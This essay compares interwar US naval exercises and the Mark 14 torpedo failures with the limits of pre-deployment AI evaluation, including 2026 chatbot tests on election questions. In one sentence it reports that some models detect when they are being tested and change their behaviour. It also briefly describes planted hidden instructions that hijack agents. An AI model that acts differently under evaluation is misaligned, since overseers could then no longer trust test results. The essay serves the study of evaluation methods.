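# What Interwar Naval Exercises Reveal About the Limits of Pre-Deployment AI Testing

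## What the navies tested, what AI developers test, and how the two compare

Between the two world wars, the world's large navies had to prepare for combat through peacetime tests and exercises. They fired weapons on test ranges, moved model ships across floors under written rules, and sent whole fleets to sea for mock battles. The war that began in 1939 showed which of their findings were correct.

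Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They test a model before its release, after which it interacts with millions of users and, increasingly, with other AI systems. Nobody yet knows how well the tests predict what happens after release. The naval record is useful because it covers both the exercises and the war that followed.

### Why the navies relied on tests

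The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. According to *Fleet Problem IX*, the US Navy's official history from the Naval History and Heritage Command, American warship building then largely stopped, Congress cut naval spending, and two half-built battle-cruisers became the aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga, which did not enter service until late 1927. *The Interwar Navy's Lessons in Preparing for Great Power Conflict*, a naval officer's thesis (Russell, 2021), gives the American allowance as 525,000 tons of battleships and other capital ships and 135,000 tons of carriers, with a ten-year halt to new battleships. Russell thinks the treaties shaped the fleet's design more than its size, because money and political support ran out before the fleet reached its tonnage limits.

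The Navy also had little recent experience to draw on. The last great fleet battle was Jutland, fought between the British and the Germans in 1916, before the United States entered the war. American officers studied it closely, and the Naval History and Heritage Command describes how it shaped the rules of their war games and the kind of battle they expected next. Aircraft and submarines had improved a good deal since then. But the Navy did have time. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a history of the period describes 23 years of almost unbroken peace, with few demanding duties overseas, in which the fleet mostly trained.

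Interwar naval tests took three main forms. A trial of a single weapon tests whether a bomb, gun or torpedo works. In 1921, for instance, American aircraft bombed an empty, motionless German battleship until it sank. A war game simulates a battle or campaign on a table or floor, under written rules and without real ships. An exercise at sea uses real ships and crews but simulates the shooting. The largest American exercises were the 21 Fleet Problems, held from 1923 to 1940.

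According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interwar Naval Experimentation Offers Lessons Today*, the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, passed the findings of its war games to the fleet, which used them to plan the year's Fleet Problem. The results of the exercise then went back to the college and to the naval staff in Washington. In 1927 the college played Fleet Problem VII on its game floor while the ships were playing it in the Caribbean, and officers later compared the two.

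A test result generalizes when it also holds in real use. *Wotan's Workshop* (McCue, 2005), a study of military experiments before the Second World War, describes a result that did not generalize, drawing on an account by the strategist Herman Kahn. In theory, each shot from a German anti-aircraft gun had a 25 percent chance of hitting an aircraft, and a proving-ground test supported that figure. In the war, the chance was about a thousand times smaller. The testers had used hand-picked crews, specially made fuzes and one target at a time, always at a height that suited the gun.

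### How a Fleet Problem worked

Fleet Problem I took place off Panama in February and March 1923, with 165 ships and nearly 40,000 men. In the scenario, a hostile fleet, Black, would attack the Panama Canal, and Blue would defend it. Colors stood for countries. Blue was usually the United States, Orange was Japan and Red was Britain.

Each commander knew only part of the scenario. The umpires' copy of the Joint Board's *Grand Joint Exercise Number 4, to Be Held in Hawaii, 1932*, an Army–Navy exercise rather than a Fleet Problem, shows how planners arranged this. Both sides received the same outline of an imaginary war, plus a "special situation" that the other side never saw. Blue learned from its sheet that Black had about 18,000 troops on Oahu and coast defenses in good condition. Black learned that some 40,000 Blue troops were on their way from the West Coast and that it would not be reinforced.

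From there the exercise was free play: both sides chose their own moves, and nobody scripted the outcome. McCue treats this as the difference between an experiment and a demonstration, because an event with only one possible outcome can be used to show something off but not to answer a question. Free play could also waste a lot of fuel. In Fleet Problem V, in 1925, the main fleets never met, and Admiral Robert Coontz, who commanded the US Fleet, remarked that it had at least shown that "fleets might pass each other unawares." Planners began the next two Fleet Problems with the opposing forces close together, which made a battle more likely but removed the search that had just proved so hard.

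In 1923 the Black commander, Admiral Edward Eberle, used his freedom to send aircraft against the canal instead of battleships. He had no aircraft carrier, because the Navy's first, Langley, was still in sea trials. He used constructive forces instead, units that exist only on paper or that a smaller real unit represents. Two battleships played carriers, and one seaplane from the battleship Oklahoma counted as a squadron of 15. It dropped ten miniature bombs, and the ruling was that they had destroyed the spillway of the Gatun Dam, which would have drained the lake that feeds the canal. (Russell has the aircraft destroying the locks on the Pacific side. Even the target of the most famous move in the exercise differs between accounts.)

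Substitutions like this one bias the result. As McCue points out, defenders are less likely to notice one aircraft than fifteen, so the stand-in favored the attacker. In 1929 a lone seaplane representing Langley's entire air group flew to the Atlantic end of the canal, and the defenders took little notice until the pilot landed, "surrendered" and explained what his plane represented. Fleet Problem IV used paper units most heavily; they made up nearly 10 percent of Blue's ships and almost 70 percent of Black's. Officers objected, and no later Fleet Problem relied on them as heavily.

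Officers serving as umpires determined the results by ruling on hits, damage and losses. For the 1932 exercise, the Joint Board put an umpire aboard every ship but let only the most senior umpires declare a ship sunk. A ship declared sunk hoisted a signal flag and sailed to a rendezvous. The standard history of the exercises is Nofi's *To Train the Fleet for War* (2010). According to a review of it by The Tides of History, searchlights and fireworks replaced gunfire, and umpires could hardly judge torpedo hits until dummy torpedoes were introduced. Officers understood the mathematics of battleship guns but had much less information about aircraft and submarines. In its review, StrategyPage reports that enthusiasts for each weapon argued fiercely for higher hit rates. One of the two reviewers says that cheating was rare, but the other says that commanders often bent the rules and sometimes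 broke them.

Umpires did not always rule realistically. In 1929, battleships caught the carrier Lexington at close range. The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that the ship should have counted as sunk, but the umpires called it heavily damaged so that it could stay in the exercise. Some umpires also belonged to the forces they were judging. A 1931 order, *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4 to be held in Hawaii, 1932*, made the commander in chief of the US Fleet the Navy's chief umpire for an exercise that included much of his own fleet.

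The last stage was the critique, in which commanders explained their decisions in front of the people they had fought, often over several days. According to Russell, 800 officers attended the critique of Fleet Problem V, from commanders of the whole force to commanders of single ships and battalions. The main conclusions after Fleet Problem I were that the Navy needed carriers, aircraft, and escorts fast enough to keep up with the fleet. Some conservative admirals attributed the result of the air raid to inaccurate simulation and an unprepared Army. They had a point about the simulation, since fifteen real aircraft would have been far easier to see coming.

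### What AI developers do before release

A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of an AI system's abilities or behavior before its release. The most common kind is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a score. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out research priorities agreed among more than 100 contributors. It gives the example of a benchmark that records how reliably a model completes programming tasks that would take a professional seconds, minutes or hours. Safety tests assess, for example, whether a model tends to deceive or how much it would help someone who wanted to build a weapon. To measure that help, researchers can run an "uplift study", which compares what people achieve with and without the model. In red-teaming, people or other models act as attackers and look for failures.

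Simulated environments matter most for testing AI agents, which are models that use tools to take actions over many steps instead of only answering questions. Testers can give an agent a task in a simulated office or computer network and watch what it does without putting real systems at risk.

All of these methods have trouble predicting how a system will perform in use. Bengio and colleagues report consistent gaps between agents' benchmark results and their reliability on real tasks. Results may also depend heavily on the set-up, including the tools and memory that testers give a model, so two evaluations of the same model may in effect test different systems. Benchmarks match military work even less well. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, objects that common benchmarks use fixed sets of questions, whereas a commander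 has to decide with poor information while an opponent tries to mislead him.

Multi-agent deployment is real use in which many AI agents affect one another, whether or not one party designed them to. Suppose one company's agent misreads a delivery date and passes on the wrong one. A supplier's agent takes the date as fact and reorders stock, and a third agent sees the order and raises a price. Each agent might have passed its own evaluation, because the fault lies in how they interacted. An attacker can start a similar chain by planting hidden instructions in text that one agent will read and act on. Bengio and colleagues list adversarial testing of several agents together among their research priorities, and describe safety practice for multi-agent systems as less settled than other parts of the field.

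### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A fleet is reasonably comparable to a large group of AI agents. It has many units, none of which sees the whole situation, and it faces an opponent who adapts. As with the agents, its failures can come from how the units interact. In Fleet Problem V, a test of a single radio set would have found nothing wrong, but both sides used their radios so freely that each located the other from the signals, and Black broke Blue's codes.

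The differences are large. A developer can copy a model exactly, and every copy carries the same flaw, whereas each captain in a fleet of 165 ships had his own habits. Copying also lets testers run an AI evaluation thousands of times, while the Navy held 21 Fleet Problems in 18 years and could never replay one to see whether the result was luck. Models also change faster than ships. Lexington and Saratoga went to war in 1941 with the same hulls they had in the 1929 exercise, but a developer may replace or retrain a model within months of testing it. Agents can run in far greater numbers than the ships of any fleet. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and change their behavior.

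The two cases also differ in purpose. The Navy knew roughly whom it would fight and where. By Russell's count, 10 of the 21 Fleet Problems tested parts of War Plan Orange, the plan for a war with Japan. Most AI agents will do office work, programming or shopping. They have no declared enemy, and their developers cannot list in advance the other agents they will meet. Naval findings about search or confusion may therefore apply better to AI agents than findings about attack.

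Others have already compared interwar naval aviation with military AI. Daniels, in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* (2023), credits the Navy's success to realistic experiments against a specific opponent, skilled handling of the bureaucracy, and partly to luck. Daniels considers the comparison limited because a carrier is one kind of ship in one service, while AI spreads across all the services and private companies lead its development. Daniels adds that an AI application that works in one setting may fail in another, so war games that assume steady AI performance are unreliable. Russell also draws the parallel, and wants to bring back large free-play exercises to prepare for a possible war with China.

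This work is about how armed forces should adopt a new technology. Only analogy supports the further step of using fleet exercises to judge what tests can predict about large numbers of interacting AI agents, most of them civilian. The naval findings come from historians and the AI findings from people who study models, and neither group has tested the link between the two sets of findings.

The naval evidence has its own weaknesses. There are few cases, and the records are patchy. McCue writes that historians who have worked in the archives have been dismayed at how much about the Fleet Problems is lost or was never written down. Hindsight also makes it easy to see a winning navy's exercises as wise. The U.S. Naval Institute article repeats Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that only the kamikaze, Japan's suicide air attacks, came as a surprise. It then cites the historian Craig Felker,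 who argues that the exercises missed the strategic effect of submarines, the importance of landings and the supply needs of a long war. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Recapturing the Interwar Navy's Strategic Magic* finds that War Plan Orange matched the real war with "only a few major changes", including unrestricted submarine warfare, carrier task forces and the atomic bomb. Those are very big exceptions, so Felker's reading seems safer.

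Historians disagree about which navies learned. Daniels writes that the Japanese leadership missed the carrier's value. *War on the Waves*, published in Military Strategy Magazine in August 2026, says the American and Japanese navies embraced carriers while the British fell behind.

Nobody in the 1920s knew much about what bombs do to large ships, so the umpires' damage rulings were partly guesswork. Yet the Fleet Problems identified the main issues of carrier warfare. McCue offers the most useful explanation, which is that the exercises addressed big questions whose answers would have been the same under a wide range of damage rules, whereas a trial that depends on a single number, like that of the German gun, has to get the details right. This is plausible, but McCue developed it after the war from examples chosen to be instructive, and it has yet to predict anything.

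## Tests of single weapons and single models

The narrowest tests try one component under fixed conditions. German gunners did this on their proving ground, and AI developers do it when they give a model a fixed list of questions. Such tests are easy to repeat and score. The best-documented naval example is the American Mark 14 torpedo. When submarines carried it to war in December 1941, it had three serious faults that almost twenty years of development had not exposed.

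### How the Navy tested the Mark 14

The Mark 14 weighed about 3,000 pounds, cost more than $10,000 and could run 4,500 yards at 46 knots, according to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*. Its most advanced part was the Mark 6 exploder, the device that set off the warhead. The Mark 6 could fire when the torpedo struck a hull, as ordinary exploders did, but it also reacted to the way a steel ship distorts the earth's magnetic field, so the torpedo could explode underneath the ship without touching it. Navies were adding protection to the sides of their large warships in the 1920s, and an explosion under the keel would avoid that protection.

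The fullest account of the testing is *Torpedoes*, a chapter in Rowland and Boyd's official history of the Bureau of Ordnance (1953), the Navy office responsible for weapons. The Naval Torpedo Station in Newport, Rhode Island, began developing the magnetic exploder in 1922. On May 8, 1926, testers towed an old submarine out to sea and sank it with their first shot. The Navy did not test the magnetic exploder destructively again before the war. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) counts two live shots, one of which failed. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) says the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target in peacetime, which is consistent with the other accounts if the 1926 torpedoes were prototypes. By these accounts, the Navy adopted its main submarine weapon after only one or two live shots.

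All the other tests were practice runs with torpedoes that the Navy wanted to recover. Newport replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid, which the torpedo expelled at the end of its run so that it would float. Crews set practice shots to pass under the target ship, to avoid damaging the ship or the torpedo. Cox adds that an upward-looking camera replaced the magnetic sensor, and that a pass under the target counted as a success. Nobody measured how far below the ship the torpedo passed.

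The bureau also kept the Mark 6 secret from the fleet, which trained with a look-alike until the summer of 1941. In 1939 the Newport station had already reported that exploders were going off early for no known reason. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the bureau that the station's engineers were not testing the device properly. The bureau ordered changes, but they were not enough.

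### The torpedo ran too deep

On December 24, 1941, the submarine Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at Japanese ships, the last four from textbook positions, and none hit. Other captains reported similar failures. The bureau blamed the crews. Matthews writes that an expert the bureau sent to Pearl Harbor in January 1942 found no fault in one crew's maintenance but still blamed the crews in his report.

By June, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in the Southwest Pacific, then borrowed a fishing net to test how deep the torpedoes ran. The Naval Historical Society of Australia's *Local Australian/USA Submarine Initiative Helps Turn the Tide of War Against Japan* (2017) reports that the submarine Skipjack fired three torpedoes through the net at Albany, Western Australia, on June 20 and 21. The crew had prepared them to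 weigh the same as live ones. According to Invention & Technology, two torpedoes set to run at 10 feet cut the net at 25 and 18 feet, and one set at zero cut it at 11. The errors were 15, 8 and 11 feet, or a little over 11 on average. Three shots are very few, but all three ran much too deep.

The bureau objected to how the crew had prepared the torpedoes. Lockwood repeated the test on July 18 with five torpedoes from the submarine Saury, and all ran deep. On August 1, after its own tests, the bureau acknowledged that the torpedoes ran an average of 10 feet too deep. Skipjack's captain, James Coe, had already complained that an 8,500-mile patrol was "an undesirable manner of gaining information" that a torpedo station could have collected on any morning.

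Rowland and Boyd trace the error to several changes. Designers had moved the depth control, which worked by sensing water pressure, toward the tail, where it did not respond correctly to depth. The bureau also kept enlarging the warhead, which made the nose heavier. The exercise head had closely matched the warhead for years but no longer did as the warhead grew, so Newport went on testing a lighter torpedo than the one submarines would fire.

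At Newport, a recorder inside each torpedo logged its depth, and the log went to the fleet with the weapon. The recorder should have caught the problem, but like the depth control, it worked out depth from water pressure and sat where the pressure was misleading, so both gave the same wrong depth. When occasional shots through nets gave a different answer, the testers trusted the recorder, because nets sag and drift. In 1938, half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California malfunctioned, and many surfaced with mud on their noses from a seabed 90 feet down. The bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud.

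### It exploded too early, and then not at all

Crews fixed the depth problem by setting their torpedoes ten feet shallower, which exposed the next fault. Torpedoes that ran far below a ship had often been too deep for the magnetic exploder to work, and the bureau had made this worse early in 1942 by advising crews to aim ten feet beneath the keel, which in practice meant about twenty. Sometimes the errors had canceled out, when a torpedo meant to strike a ship's side ran underneath instead and the magnetic exploder set it off there.

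Once the torpedoes ran at the right depth, they entered a ship's magnetic field from the side, and some exploded as much as 50 feet short of the ship. Newport had done most of its tests at one magnetic latitude, and a ship's field has a different shape near the equator. On April 9, 1943, the submarine Tunny moved between the columns of a Japanese convoy and fired ten torpedoes at three aircraft carriers from less than 900 yards. The crew heard seven explosions, but all were early, and the carriers suffered only light damage.

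An early explosion can look exactly like a hit through a periscope, so nobody could say how often torpedoes exploded early. Submariners estimated about 10 percent of shots, while the bureau, working from combat reports, estimated no more than 2 percent. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, finally ordered crews to switch off the magnetic feature. Cox dates the order to June 24, 1943, and two other accounts also give June, but Rowland and Boyd give July 24. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had led the exploder's design in the 1920s and now commanded the submarines based in Australia, kept his crews using the feature until the spring of 1944.

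With the magnetic feature off, everything depended on the contact mechanism, and that was faulty too. On July 24, 1943, the submarine Tinosa attacked the Tonan Maru No. 3, a Japanese tanker of more than 19,000 tons. Its first six torpedoes, fired from long range and at a poor angle, stopped the ship. The captain, Lawrence Daspit, then moved to within 875 yards and fired nine more, one after another, at an almost perfect angle. None exploded. He took his last torpedo home for inspection. (A crewman's recollection, which Matthews takes from a television documentary, has a different sequence and more torpedoes. Rowland and Boyd agree with the total of 15.)

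Back in Hawaii, the inspectors found nothing wrong with the sixteenth torpedo. On August 31, Lockwood, who now commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor, had three others with live warheads fired at an underwater cliff. Two exploded. A diver attached a line to the third, and the crew hauled it up and took it apart. The firing pin had moved but struck too weakly.

Officers then dropped warheads full of concrete from a crane onto a steel plate. Seven out of ten failed when the plate was flat, as in a head-on hit, but all of them worked when it was at an angle. The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. A glancing blow left it free to move, but a square hit jammed it against its guides, so well-aimed torpedoes were more likely to fail.

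Rowland and Boyd give the height of the drop as 900 feet, while Invention & Technology gives 90. The impact speed favors 90. Ignoring air resistance, an object that falls from a height *h* lands at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 90 feet that is about 76 feet per second, or 45 knots, close to the Mark 14's running speed of 46 knots. A 900-foot fall would end at more than 140 knots, too fast to reproduce an impact at sea.

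In the late 1930s Newport's engineers had tested the pin mechanism, found too much friction and fitted a stronger spring, which worked. Later torpedoes ran faster and hit harder, which cancelled the improvement, and no one noticed. Wartime reports did little to reveal the problem. In mid-1943 the submarine command counted only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, with over 600 hits. The drop tests, which covered only the worst angle, gave a failure rate of 70 percent.

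A lighter firing pin solved the problem. The submarine Barb left Pearl Harbor with the first modified torpedoes on September 30, 1943, and by January 1944 the Mark 14 was performing well almost everywhere.

### Was money the problem?

Cox puts much of the blame on small budgets, and this explanation has some merit. Torpedoes were expensive, factories were making only about 60 Mark 14s a month when the war began, and each live shot destroyed one. By contrast, Cox writes, Japan fired live torpedoes at target ships many times and went to war with reliable ones.

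But the tests that settled the matter needed a fishing net, a cliff and a crane. Matthews points out that Newport could have dropped dummy warheads in peacetime. Admiral William Blandy, who took over the bureau in 1941, had reached the same conclusion in an angry letter to Newport. He ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device until it had passed tests as close to battle conditions as possible. Lack of money can explain why there were so few live shots, but not why the exercise heads were outdated or why nobody checked the recorder properly.

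The bureau's doubts were not pure stubbornness, though. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 percent of their torpedoes and others with less than 10 percent, using the same equipment in the same waters. From Washington, that looked like a difference between captains. (Part of it was, since some captains had learned excessive caution in peacetime exercises.)

The Navy had also designed the exploder for use against protected battleships, but its submarines spent most of the war sinking merchant ships, which had no such protection. Matthews argues that the need for a magnetic exploder had largely disappeared by the 1930s, when new battleships became too fast for submarines to accompany. But Powers, a naval officer writing in the *International Journal of Naval History*, cites an American fleet commander who in 1936 still expected submarines to attack large warships and leave trade routes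 alone at the start of a war. The order to attack all Japanese shipping came on December 7, 1941, the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Aircraft torpedoes and anti-aircraft guns

The Mark 13 aerial torpedo shows how a test can detect a fault and still mislead. Peacetime drops were rare, but they revealed that the torpedo often ran off course, ran too deep or did not run at all. The Navy concluded that it was hitting the water too hard, and told pilots to fly low and slow. At Midway, in June 1942, Japanese defenders shot down nearly every American torpedo bomber, and none of the bombers scored a hit. Cox reports that extensive tests after the battle pointed to the angle at which the torpedo entered the water, more than its speed or height, as the cause of the damage. Flying low and slow made the torpedo land flat, which broke more parts, and also made the aircraft easier to shoot down.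 By 1944, the torpedo had a stronger tail and a ring that slowed it in the air, which let crews release it at 260 knots from as high as 800 feet.

Anti-aircraft gunnery suffered from similar overconfidence, and not only on the German proving ground. A gunner can predict where a target on a steady path will be, but a pilot under fire has good reason to change course. A 1981 article by Murray for the U.S. Naval Institute quotes a claim, made when the British government presented its 1937 naval budget, that anti-aircraft guns had made the fleet "the least attractive target" an enemy could choose. On December 10, 1941, Japanese aircraft sank the battleship Prince of Wales and the battle-cruiser Repulse off Malaya. Murray blames the loss directly on this overconfidence and argues that the British were also overconfident in asdic, an early form of sonar. The two ships had also sailed without fighter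 cover, so their loss is weaker evidence about peacetime gunnery tests than the Mark 14 is about peacetime torpedo trials.

### Chatbots and voting questions

AI has no equally complete case. Lockwood could compare Newport's log for a torpedo with the hole it made in a net. The equivalent for a model would be comparing its developer's pre-release test score with its error rate when real users ask the same kind of question. The general gap between agents' results on benchmarks and in real work is not enough to judge how far to trust a particular score.

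The American midterm elections of November 2026 supplied part of such a comparison, because several outside groups tested chatbots the public was already using. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

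Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to send text to a model from their own software. The website or app that most people use can add standing instructions, web search and filters, so the same model may answer differently there. The nonprofit says it got comparable results through the web interface.

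If that is right, Anthropic's explanation accounts for little of the error rate. But "comparable" is vague. Testers could settle the question by running the same list on both versions on the same day and publishing both scores. Any bias from missing safeguards would have made Claude look worse than it was, whereas Newport's light exercise heads made the torpedo look better.

The same argument had come up two years earlier. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), expert raters judged about half of the answers from a group of models inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2, for example, produced the false claim that Californians could vote by text message. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers had used developer interfaces. That was a fair complaint about the method, but the results still mattered to anyone using a product that another company had built on Llama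 2 through such an interface. A model can have several uses, and a test may match only one of them.

One way around the problem is to test what voters see. CyberScoop reports that the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit, did this with the free version of ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google Search. In CyberScoop's summary, companies have reduced errors on basic election questions but still fall short in important ways.

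Results vary widely even among tests of released products. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29 percent of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Without the answers that were only incomplete or unclear, the figure falls to 12 percent, which is ISD's estimate of the share that could seriously mislead a voter. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a Forum AI test in which nearly 36 percent of election answers from four chatbots had at least one factual error. The groups tested different models in different months and counted different things as errors, so these numbers cannot show whether chatbots were improving.

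These figures also do not measure the error rates that voters experienced, because the testers chose the questions. A real voter may leave out the county, assume the wrong date or ask several follow-up questions. Many people are exposed in any case. McQue's report cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they use chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them.

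### When a narrow test is enough

Some component tests of the Mark 14 also generalized very well. Skipjack's three shots gave an average depth error within about a foot of the bureau's later figure, and crews who corrected for it got the depth they wanted. The crane drops identified a fault that explained what had happened to Tinosa, and the lighter pin worked in combat. Both tests used the real hardware, or a copy with the right weight, and reproduced the condition that mattered, which was launch from a submarine for Skipjack's shots and a square hit at 45 knots for the crane drops. The testers also measured the results independently of the torpedo's own instruments.

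By analogy, a test of one model should be most reliable when it uses the version that people will use, with the same instructions, tools and filters, on questions like theirs. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, but two models that learned from similar data may share a mistake and agree about it. The faulty depth recorder suggests having human experts check the grades occasionally, which would serve the same purpose as the fishing net. As with the stronger spring, a test result can also become outdated, because a developer who updates a model or gives it new tools has changed what was tested. The naval record makes these effects plausible but cannot show how large they are in AI.

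Testing a single unit under realistic conditions cannot reveal faults that appear only when several units act together. The Mark 6 exploder had a device that locked the firing pin when another torpedo exploded nearby, so that the first torpedo in a salvo would not set off the rest. Crews disabled this device after the Navy discovered early in the war that it could stop the exploder from working properly. Firing one torpedo at a target could not have shown whether the device worked, because no other torpedo exploded nearby. Evaluating one model at a time has the same gap, since agents that are safe individually may still be unsafe as a group.

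## Table-top war games and simulated worlds of AI agents

Finding faults that appear only when many units act together requires a test with many units. The Navy could send the whole fleet to sea for such a test only about once a year. The Naval War College in Newport could simulate a battle on its floor in a few days, using any ships it liked, including types nobody had built. Researchers now do something similar when they put a group of AI agents in an invented town and watch what happens. In both cases, the people who write the rules also decide which consequences are possible.

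### How the Newport games worked

The players were officers studying at the college for a year. According to *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2017), a history that the Navy commissioned, students typically played at least eight games, and each class also played a month-long "Big Game" that covered a whole campaign. Before playing, every student wrote an "estimate of the situation", which set out the mission, the enemy's options and the student's own, and ended in a decision. The staff then settled on one plan for each side, and the students commanded fleets and squadrons.

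Games usually began on charts. Players drew their moves on tracing paper, and a plotter copied both sides' tracings onto a master chart to see whether any forces would sight each other. When the fleets met, play moved to the floor, where each move represented three minutes. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Jutland War Game at the US Naval War College* reproduces the instructions for one such game. Screens hid the fleets while the players set up. Submarine commanders went to separate rooms when their boats submerged. One officer delayed each signal by the time it would have taken to send, and others plotted the track of every torpedo and scored the gunfire. Army officers, Marines and Navy doctors did much of the scoring, since they would never command a fleet and did not need the practice.

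The rule book grew from about 20 small pages before 1914 to more than 100 in the 1920s. At its center were tables, first drawn up in 1922, that measured all damage in one unit: a penetrating hit by a 14-inch shell. Each ship had a "life" of so many hits. A large carrier could take twelve, and a converted merchant ship four and a half. To compare whole fleets, the college used a simple formula:

fighting strength = total hitting power × total life

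Doubling a fleet of identical ships doubles both terms, so the fleet's strength quadruples. The naval treaties allowed the United States five battleships for every three Japanese ones, which by this formula is an advantage of 25 to 9, or nearly three to one. But Japan could cancel that advantage by disabling two of every five American battleships before the main battle. Both the students who played Japan and the real Japanese navy planned to wear the Americans down first.

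The aircraft rules rested on much less evidence. In the 1923 edition, a fighter could take off every 15 seconds, but aircraft could land only every two minutes, and one landing in twenty wrecked the plane. Two 100-pound bombs were enough to destroy a carrier's flight deck, and half the torpedoes dropped by aircraft ran properly. Rear Admiral Ernest King, who headed the Navy's aviation bureau, pointed out in 1935 that no war had yet really tested aircraft at sea, so these rules were partly opinion.

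### A battle off Truk

*Tactical Problem II-1934-SR. Critique* (MacFall, 1933), by a captain at the college, describes one game move by move. Six months into an imaginary war with Orange (Japan), Blue (the United States) held the Pacific atoll of Truk and had to get a convoy from there to Manila. Blue had five battleships and a carrier. Orange, about 100 miles to the northeast, had four battleships, a carrier and three battle cruisers, which were faster than battleships but had thinner armor.

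Play began at 5 a.m. game time. Within little more than an hour, each side's scouting aircraft had found the other's main fleet. At 6:25 a Blue scout found the Orange carrier, and Blue sent 18 bombers to attack it. On the way they passed 57 Orange aircraft flying toward Blue's battleships, and neither group attacked the other. MacFall asked whether the players would have held back in a real battle. The Orange aircraft then came across Blue's carrier, and 16 bombers wrecked its flight deck. Blue's bombers soon did the same to Orange's carrier, losing seven planes. Orange's surviving carrier aircraft had nowhere to land and began coming down in the sea as they ran out of fuel. Blue's aircraft flew back to Truk to rearm.

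Orange's torpedo planes attacked the Blue battleships through a smoke screen. They launched 13 torpedoes, of which seven ran and three hit. Blue's planes launched seven, of which three ran and one hit. Ten of the 20 torpedoes ran, the share that the 1923 rules allowed. An Orange submarine then hit a fourth battleship.

Blue's submarines did more damage. The Blue commander had kept them between the two fleets, and several let Orange's cruisers pass overhead to wait for bigger ships. "Maybe they would have done this in action, but I doubt it," MacFall wrote. By a little after 9 a.m., the submarines had hit one battleship three times and two battle cruisers once each, and Orange's battle line had lost its speed advantage. The battleships were exchanging fire at about 30,000 yards. The staff stopped the game at 9:18, just as the heavy gunfire was beginning. MacFall said many games ended at that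 point.

MacFall called the defense of carriers one of the Navy's most important unsolved problems. The Naval War College's *Tactical Problem II-1934-SR. Comment of Research Department* (1933) concluded that carriers near the battle line were "almost sure to suffer serious damage." Earlier games had produced similar results, and the Navy's next large carrier, Yorktown, had a light wooden flight deck that the crew could repair quickly. The finding that carriers were vulnerable did not depend much on the exact rule for bomb damage, because a flight deck is a large and fragile target whether it takes two bombs to wreck or six.

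The submarines' success is more doubtful. In MacFall's account, some torpedoes failed to run, but every one that hit a ship damaged it. The Mark 14 torpedoes that American submarines took to war were far less reliable. A simulation reproduces any error in the component tests it is based on, and nobody playing the game could have noticed this error.

### The 1933 Big Game

The Senior Class of 1933 had already played the most influential of the games. Under the war plan of the time, the fleet would steam directly from Hawaii to the Philippines, passing through island chains that Japan governed. Officers called this strategy the "through ticket to Manila." In the game, Orange attacked the Blue fleet among those islands. Blue reached Dumanquilas Bay, in the southern Philippines, with a stronger fleet than Orange's, but torpedoes had damaged most of its battleships.

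Blue was ahead, going by the ships still afloat. Captain Wilbur van Auken, who ran the college's Research Department, asked what would happen next. A torpedoed battleship stays afloat only while its pumps are running. Dumanquilas had no dry dock. Manila had one, but it was built for the battleships of 1907, which were about half the size. The nearest suitable docks were at Pearl Harbor. Orange could take its damaged ships home, repair them and return with the stronger fleet.

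The college's president sent this analysis to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, and the plan changed. The fleet would now advance step by step, capturing islands and setting up repair bases. By 1935 the joint Army and Navy plan no longer included relieving the Philippines. The Marines took up amphibious assault as their main task, and the Navy later developed floating dry docks. After rebuilding its fleet in 1942 and 1943, the Navy crossed the Pacific in much this way.

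Van Auken's argument hardly depended on the damage tables. Even if each torpedo had done half the damage, some battleships would still have needed a dock thousands of miles away. This fits McCue's explanation of why rough exercises can answer big questions. It also helped that somebody kept thinking about the game after play stopped, because the state of the fleets at the end pointed to the opposite conclusion.

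It is less certain how far the game caused the change. Friedman infers the connection mainly from the timing and from the analysis having reached the top of the Navy. But a note in the same book says that in 1930 the Navy had listened in on Japanese maneuvers, found that Japan apparently had an answer to the American plan, and had to revise the plan. In the Hoover Institution's webinar *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), Friedman adds that an Army officer responded to the game by saying the Army had always known Manila would fall before the fleet arrived. The game may have done more to settle an old argument than to discover anything new.

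### When one number decides the answer

Admiral William Sims, the college's president, used the new damage tables in 1922 to compare the British and American fleets under the Washington treaty. He announced that the treaty left the British stronger. But his data gave the main British gun, the 15-inch, too high a muzzle velocity (the speed at which a shell leaves the barrel), which made it look better than the best American gun, a 16-inch. With a realistic figure, the British gun fell between the American 16-inch and 14-inch guns, and the American fleet came out ahead. Friedman's book treats the wrong velocity as an error, but in the webinar Friedman says that Sims cheated.

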